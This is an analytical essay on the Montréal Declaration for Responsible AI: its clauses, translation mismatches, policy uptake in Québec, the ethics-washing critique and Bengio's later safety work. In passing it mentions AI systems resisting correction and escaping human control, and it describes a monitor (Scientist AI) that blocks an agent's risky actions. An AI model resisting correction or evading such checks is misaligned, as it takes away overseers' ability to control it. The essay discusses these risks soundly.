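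In the French version of clause 8.2, the high probability seems to apply to the danger that misuse would create, whereas in English it applies to the misuse itself. If misuse is unlikely but would almost certainly cause a disaster, only the French clause recommends restricting access. Clause 5.5, on public access to government algorithms, makes an exception for systems that would be dangerous if misused, which fits the French reading better. The Montréal Declaration website offers the text in ten languages, so readers of the other translations may get either meaning.

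Restricting access also conflicts with clause 5.10, under which AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Publishing general findings while withholding the working algorithm could reconcile the two, but not when the findings are detailed enough for others to rebuild the algorithm. Clause 8.5 raises a similar problem. It favours sharing information about flaws worldwide in high-risk sectors, but publishing a security flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers. In both cases, the reading rules permit a compromise but do not specify what it should be.

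The clauses of Principle 8 deal with errors and misuse by people. They do not mention the loss of human control over AI, a danger Bengio later warned about prominently. Clause 5.7 comes closer, since it requires that people can verify at all times that a system is doing what its programmers meant it to do, but it does not cover a system that resists correction. The omission fits Dilhac and Abrassart's view in 2018 that intelligent machines remained tools for well-defined tasks. The preliminary version's principle of autonomy went further by calling for responsible control of the autonomy of computer systems, a phrase missing from the final principle.

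### Intelligibility, weapons and the environment

Clause 5.1 requires systems that make important decisions about people to be intelligible to their creators. According to the glossary, this means that someone with the necessary knowledge can understand the system's mathematical model and the processes that determine it. Nearly every neural network passes on a weak reading of this definition, because its engineers know the equations and the training method. Most of today's largest models would fail on a stronger reading, which also requires engineers to understand why the network gave a particular answer. The stronger reading fits the principle's purpose better, but it would exclude many systems from medicine, lending and hiring.

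Clause 5.3 gives public authorities and other interested parties access to the code so they can check it. The code of a system that learns may reveal little about its behaviour, which depends largely on its training data and learned numerical weights. Inspectors would also need access to the data and weights, or at least the ability to run their own tests.

Clause 9.3 reserves the decision to kill for human beings. On 2 November 2017, the day the Montréal forum opened, Bengio and other leading Canadian AI researchers published a letter asking Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support an international ban on autonomous weapons. They sought a legal ban, whereas the clause is a moral rule for anyone who accepts it. Neither settles what counts as a human decision. For example, an officer might order a drone to attack any armed person in an area during the next six hours, leaving the drone to choose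 each target.

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They have long disagreed about whether any new rules should be binding.

Principle 10 uses "strong" sustainability in the technical sense that resource use and pollution must stay within the planet's limits, and nobody may treat machines or other artificial capital as a substitute for lost natural resources. The clauses beneath it are weaker. They call for the greatest energy efficiency, less waste and smaller effects on ecosystems, all of which are compatible with rapid growth in total use. If the energy needed for each query falls by half while the number of queries triples, total consumption rises by 50%. The drafters knew of this problem, since their glossary has an entry on the "rebound effect".

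Recent figures suggest that efficiency alone will not be enough. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and projects about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use but is a major cause of its growth. Whether this growth breaches principle 10 depends partly on where the electricity comes from, and the Declaration sets no limit to judge it against.

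### Comparison with other sets of principles

The project team compared its draft with other texts. In *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA*, Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018) collected 230 ethical recommendations from seven documents, including Google's principles, the Asilomar principles and two French reports, and sorted them under the draft's seven values. They found few sharp contrasts. This may reflect real agreement, but they also suggest that the texts avoided divisive subjects and came from rich Western countries with similar values.

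Gibert and colleagues considered the draft's concern for all sentient beings one of its most original features, because none of the seven documents mentioned animal welfare. The final text keeps this concern. A company that uses AI to keep more chickens in less space would have to consider the chickens' welfare as well as the price of eggs. Gibert and colleagues also acknowledged gaps in the draft. Its principle of democracy did not address who should control AI, and its principle of privacy did not address transparency. The fifth principle of the final text covers both subjects, so the comparison, as well as the workshops, may have influenced the revision.

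Solidarity is less common as a separate principle. A Council of Europe survey found that documents from its member states emphasised solidarity more than those from elsewhere. Canada is not a member, but the Montréal text resembles the European ones in this respect.

The texts differ more in whom they address and what authority they have. The Asilomar text devotes a separate group of principles to long-term issues, including systems that improve themselves. The Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now launched in May 2018, rests on existing human-rights law, so it addresses states as holders of legal duties. It also insists on an effective remedy for victims, which the Montréal text lacks. The European Commission's expert group, which published its guidelines in April 2019, had a direct route into EU policy. Members of the Montréal team had taken part in its work the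 previous autumn. The OECD principles of May 2019 are also non-binding, but governments adopted them. The Montréal text addresses a wider audience than any of these, from programmers to citizens who want to raise an alarm, but no one it addresses has to report on what they did with it.

Other researchers tried to find a common core in such lists. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) grouped 47 principles from six documents, including the Montréal Declaration, by content. Most fitted four principles already used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, for questions about how a system works and who is responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls (2019) developed this synthesis further in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*.

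The number five depends partly on how finely one sorts the principles. Roger Clarke drew on 30 sets of principles and arrived at a list of 50. A short list is easier to remember and compare, but it loses detail. Montréal's ten principles would fit the five headings fairly well. Equity and diversity, for example, would go under justice. The demand in clause 5.6 that citizens deliberate on the aims and limits of public AI fits less easily, because a government could explain a system perfectly without giving anyone a say in it.

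This analysis used the Montréal text publicly available on 1 May 2018, which was the preliminary version with seven principles, although the 2019 article appeared after the final text. The difference matters most for explicability. Under the draft, people would have access to the types of information an algorithm uses, but there were no separate requirements that systems be intelligible and decisions justifiable. The five-principle framework is therefore poor evidence of what the final Declaration contains, especially on explicability, the one principle that Floridi and Cowls considered new to AI.

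## Putting the Declaration into policy and judging its effects

The project's full report, Déclaration de Montréal (2018), ends with eight public policy recommendations in four priority areas: algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the inclusion of diversity, and the ecological transition. The team addressed them mainly to people involved in AI development in Québec and Canada, and did not include every proposal from the workshops. Because the recommendations are more specific than the ten principles, it is easier to check whether anyone carried them out.

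| No. | Subject | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent monitoring and public consultation | A report every two years on the performance and effects of public algorithms |
| 2 | Audit and certification | Compulsory certification of the AIS that public bodies use, with a public online library of certified systems |
| 3 | Digital literacy | Training spaces in libraries and community centres |
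| 4 | Training in ethics | Ethics, social science and law in engineering degrees |
| 5 | Inclusive development | Tests of AIS on different groups to find unequal treatment |
| 6 | Political manipulation of information | A shared fact-checking body for news sites |
| 7 | International development | A world fund for AI centres in poorer countries |
| 8 | Environmental footprint | Public environmental assessments covering a system's whole life cycle |

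### Three recommendations and what followed

Québec came closest to carrying out the first recommendation. Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) presented the observatory now called Obvia on 3 December 2018, the day before the launch of the Declaration's final text. Obvia's director, Lyse Langlois, also co-wrote the Declaration and said that it would guide the observatory's thinking and research.

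But the recommendation supported an observatory project that was already under way. Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018) describes a workshop on the project the previous March. The Fonds organised it with Université de Montréal, and nearly a hundred people attended.

It also described a more demanding body than the one Québec got. The reports on public algorithms were to examine how several systems together affect the same person. For example, one algorithm might select a family for a benefits check while another gives its child low priority for help at school, and each could look acceptable on its own. There is little sign that Obvia has taken on this task, and as a research network, it cannot compel ministries to give it access to their systems.

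Progress on certification was slower and only partial. In 2024 the province required public bodies to declare every project that uses AI, according to the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique* (2024). The ministry was responding to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, an advisory body that had proposed a public register that February. A register would list which systems exist but would not show whether anyone had checked them.

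A ministerial order of June 2024 (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024) set out official principles for public bodies and allowed for checks on whether they respect them. This is closer to the audits that the team wanted. However, the current edition, *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025), leaves much of the justification to the organisations themselves. For instance, a body can support its claim to respect the security principle with a written opinion from the information-security officer. Compulsory certification by another party, the most demanding part of the recommendation, does not seem to have followed.

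The same document partly matches the recommendation on environmental assessments. Under it, a public body can show that it respects the principle of sustainability by assessing its AI project's environmental impact and considering the result when choosing a technology. But the document lists this as one way to comply and does not call for publication of the assessment. The team had wanted public assessments so that buyers and investors could use them.

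### Citation, collaboration and resemblance

The clearest evidence that the Declaration influenced policy is a page of definitions in Québec's strategy for AI in government, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor's *Stratégie d'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique* (2021). The strategy attributes seven definitions to the Declaration, including those of AI, algorithm and digital literacy. This is a direct official citation, but only of the glossary, which is probably the least controversial part of the Declaration. The ministry's 2025 principles use the OECD's definition of AI instead.

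The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) also named the Declaration as a guide for companies and public bodies. It added that people were questioning whether such instruments could work on a large scale.

Resemblance is weaker evidence. The 2025 document has twelve principles for public bodies, among them inclusion, explainability, responsibility and human oversight, but never mentions the Declaration. Similar ideas appear in the OECD principles and many other texts. It also differs from the Declaration in ways that matter:

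- It has no principle of solidarity, and does not call for citizens to deliberate on the aims of public AI.
- It adds efficiency and digital sovereignty, which includes a preference for Québec or other Canadian suppliers where possible.
- It holds public bodies fully responsible for their systems' decisions, even when the systems act autonomously. Clause 9.5 of the Declaration is more lenient.

The Gouvernement du Québec has said that its AI measures for 2024–2026 will follow the ministry's principles. Inside the administration, these principles now fill the role that the Declaration's supporters might have hoped it would fill.

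Québec's privacy reform, known as Law 25, uses wording similar to the Declaration's. Since September 2023, people subject to a fully automated decision have been able to ask for the "principal factors and parameters" that led to it. The French version of the Declaration's clause on justification also refers to the most important factors and parameters. The similarity makes influence plausible, but it doesn't establish where legislators got the phrase, and European data-protection law already gave people related rights.

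Less evidence suggests that the Declaration influenced federal policy. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to assess an automated system's impact before they use it, and sets stricter conditions for systems with greater effects. It does not cite the Declaration. The 2018 report lists the federal Treasury Board's work on impact assessment among existing initiatives, so the Declaration cannot have prompted that work. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in June 2022 to regulate "high-impact" systems, does not cite the Declaration either. It lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

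The people who wrote the Declaration may have had more lasting influence than its text. In August 2026, four parties in Québec's National Assembly endorsed a code of conduct for AI in politics before the October election. IVADO (2026) developed the code with CEIMIA, a Montréal centre of expertise that the governments of Canada and Québec had announced for the Global Partnership on AI. Catherine Régis and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who both helped write the Declaration, directed the work with Christian Gagné of Université Laval. IVADO's account of the code's purpose and four principles does not mention the Declaration.

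The code shows how much voluntary commitments depend on interpretation. It commits the parties to being transparent and not using AI to produce misleading content. The Coalition avenir Québec said this meant it had committed to using no AI in the campaign, and Québec solidaire described an agreement by all parties not to use it for electoral purposes. The Liberal leader instead called for using AI in a transparent, responsible and secure way. A party that ran an honest, labelled AI-generated advertisement would break the commitment as the Coalition and Québec solidaire described it, but not as the Liberal leader did.

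### Signatures, tools and the promised revision

People and organisations can sign the Declaration, but signing does not lead to any inspection. The best evidence on what signatories do comes from Alexandre Bretel's *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023). Bretel, a doctoral student from Grenoble who worked at Mila in autumn 2023, contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewed about ten, or around one in fifteen. Those that agreed to talk were probably more committed than average.

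Some signatories signed the Declaration after personal experiences such as harassment, bereavement or identity theft. Many had little connection with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics. Although responsibility was the principle that received the most attention, they often understood it simply as another word for ethics.

One organisation interviewed had an ethicist supervise a project from design to market, and its engineers delegated responsibility to that person. Another wanted to show users the model's reasoning so that they could reach their own conclusions. A participant from the social economy relied on democratic governance, with one vote for each person whatever their share of the capital. But Bretel does not report any product that a signatory changed or abandoned because of the Declaration. Such cases may have gone unreported, since the study was small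 and focused on how the organisations understood responsibility.

The first of these practices, giving an ethicist the power to delay a launch, may improve a product considerably. But it weakens the responsibility it is meant to protect if the engineers simply hand the problem over to the ethicist.

Teams can use Obvia's 41-question guide for practical help. Dilhac's Algora Lab took the consultation method abroad. In 2020 it worked with Mila on the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics, a series of online discussions about a draft of UNESCO's recommendation on the subject. Member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021. The collaboration shows that an international organisation found the Montréal approach useful, but UNESCO also consulted many others, so the effect of these discussions is hard to isolate.

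The promised revision does not appear to have happened. In 2018 the team called the first result "Year 1" of a continuing process. Some of the Declaration's authors met on 1 February 2023 to discuss how to apply it. Later that year Bretel saw no need to update the Declaration's concepts, even for generative AI, but thought the recommendations might need changes.

This is a reasonable view of broad ideas such as autonomy or equity. But a short revision could have corrected faults unrelated to new technology, such as the 51% threshold for reliability and the mismatches between the French and English versions.

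### The charge of ethics-washing

The philosopher Éric Martin made one of the broadest attacks in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* (2021). He argues that AI ethics accompanies industrial growth by taking the expansion of AI for granted and helping society adapt to it. He thinks philosophers should instead ask whether society wants this kind of development at all.

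Public spending provides some support for the argument. Québec announced more than $475 million for its AI sector in three successive budgets starting in 2017–18, according to the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor. The money went to research, computing power and business adoption, among other things. A consultation that began after the first of these budgets could influence how the sector grew, but was unlikely to stop that growth.

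The 2018 report's recommendations are a better reply to Martin's objection than its remark that criticism alone would not change innovation. If authorities had to audit risky systems before release, they could refuse some of them. Martin's objection therefore seems stronger as a criticism of what governments did afterwards than of the team's proposals as a whole.

In *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec : un réseau tricoté serré* (2020), Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras described Québec's AI sector as a closely connected network in which a small number of people link universities, companies, investors and public bodies. The Declaration's history fits this description fairly well. Yoshua Bengio was scientific director of both Mila and IVADO when he helped write it, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Obvia later held a day on responsible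 AI in industry with the Fonds de recherche du Québec and Ubisoft La Forge, a research unit of the video-game company.

Such ties do not prove bad faith. Québec has a limited number of AI specialists, and people who never speak to companies would struggle to write useful rules for them. The greater problem is that members of the same network wrote the principles and helped to assess the results. Dilhac was one of three supervisors of Bretel, who studied the Declaration's impact. Université de Montréal also lists a "Process and Impact Evaluation" team led by Lise Gauvin, dean of its school of public health, but Bretel's study cites no evaluation by this team.

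Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin examined how the AI field justified itself in *How to Translate Artificial Intelligence?* (2020). They argued that the Declaration let its promoters set the terms of the debate on ethical AI while avoiding substantive commitments. On this view, the organisers could use public criticism to extend the project by adding a principle or holding another workshop.

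The team had anticipated part of this criticism. In its report, it asks whether the Declaration is a rather vain academic exercise and whether there are already too many such manifestos. It accepts that history gives some basis for doubting governments' ability and willingness to regulate profitable technologies, and notes that the ethical codes of Google, Microsoft and IBM rest mainly on self-regulation. The call for compulsory certification was a substantive proposal, but it placed the obligation on governments rather than on the people who wrote or signed the Declaration.

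Ethics-washing means using ethical statements to improve an image or avoid binding rules without changing conduct, so weak results alone do not establish it. There are several warning signs: the Declaration has no means of enforcement, its authors had ties to industry, and there is no well-documented case of it changing a decision. One of Bretel's interviewees, a signatory, remarked that ethicists were regulating new technologies for longer and longer because this was cheaper and more flexible for organisations, which is close to what the critics say.

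Some evidence counts against the charge that the Declaration's authors wanted ethical principles to replace legislation. Bengio told *Nature* in April 2019 that "self-regulation is not going to work", and compared it to voluntary taxation. In 2023 he joined other researchers and business leaders in urging Parliament to pass the federal AI bill. The charge therefore looks unproven against the authors as a group. It may be fair to some signatories, but nobody has collected enough evidence to say how many.

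### Yoshua Bengio after 2018

Bengio's scientific reputation helped the Declaration attract attention, especially after he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on deep learning. At that time, his public warnings were mostly about people using AI to do harm, such as through autonomous weapons and political manipulation.

Bengio's priorities changed after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That July he told a United States Senate subcommittee that AI might reach human level within a few years or decades, whereas researchers had previously thought it could take decades or even centuries. The shorter timeline would leave much less time to work out how to keep control of systems more capable than their makers, a problem the Declaration's clauses on prudence had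 not mentioned.

Bengio later chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. It covers most of the concerns of 2018, including bias, privacy, employment and environmental damage, but adds possible catastrophes such as loss of control.

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal that he said would "prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". Its main project, Scientist AI, is designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it to estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and their software would block the action if that probability was too high.

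A technical safeguard differs from the remedies in the Declaration, which relied mainly on rules, training and public debate. A company could follow all the Declaration's rules in good faith and still build a dangerous system, because researchers do not yet know how to make highly capable agents reliably do what people intend. But a technical safeguard would also need rules, since a company under commercial pressure could leave it out or set the permitted risk too high.

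There is no sign that the other authors followed Bengio as a group. Before this change, Jocelyn Maclure had argued in *The New AI Spring* (2019) that inflated claims about superintelligence distracted people from AI's more immediate problems. Régis and Dilhac's work on the 2026 code dealt with disinformation, which the 2018 recommendations had already covered. Joëlle Pineau stayed in industry, moving from Meta to the Canadian AI company Cohere in 2025.

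Bengio kept much of the Declaration's political outlook. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he warned that advanced AI could concentrate power and threaten democracy, and proposed an international network of nonprofit laboratories to develop defences against dangerous systems. He wanted democratic oversight of these laboratories, so that no single company or government could control what they built.
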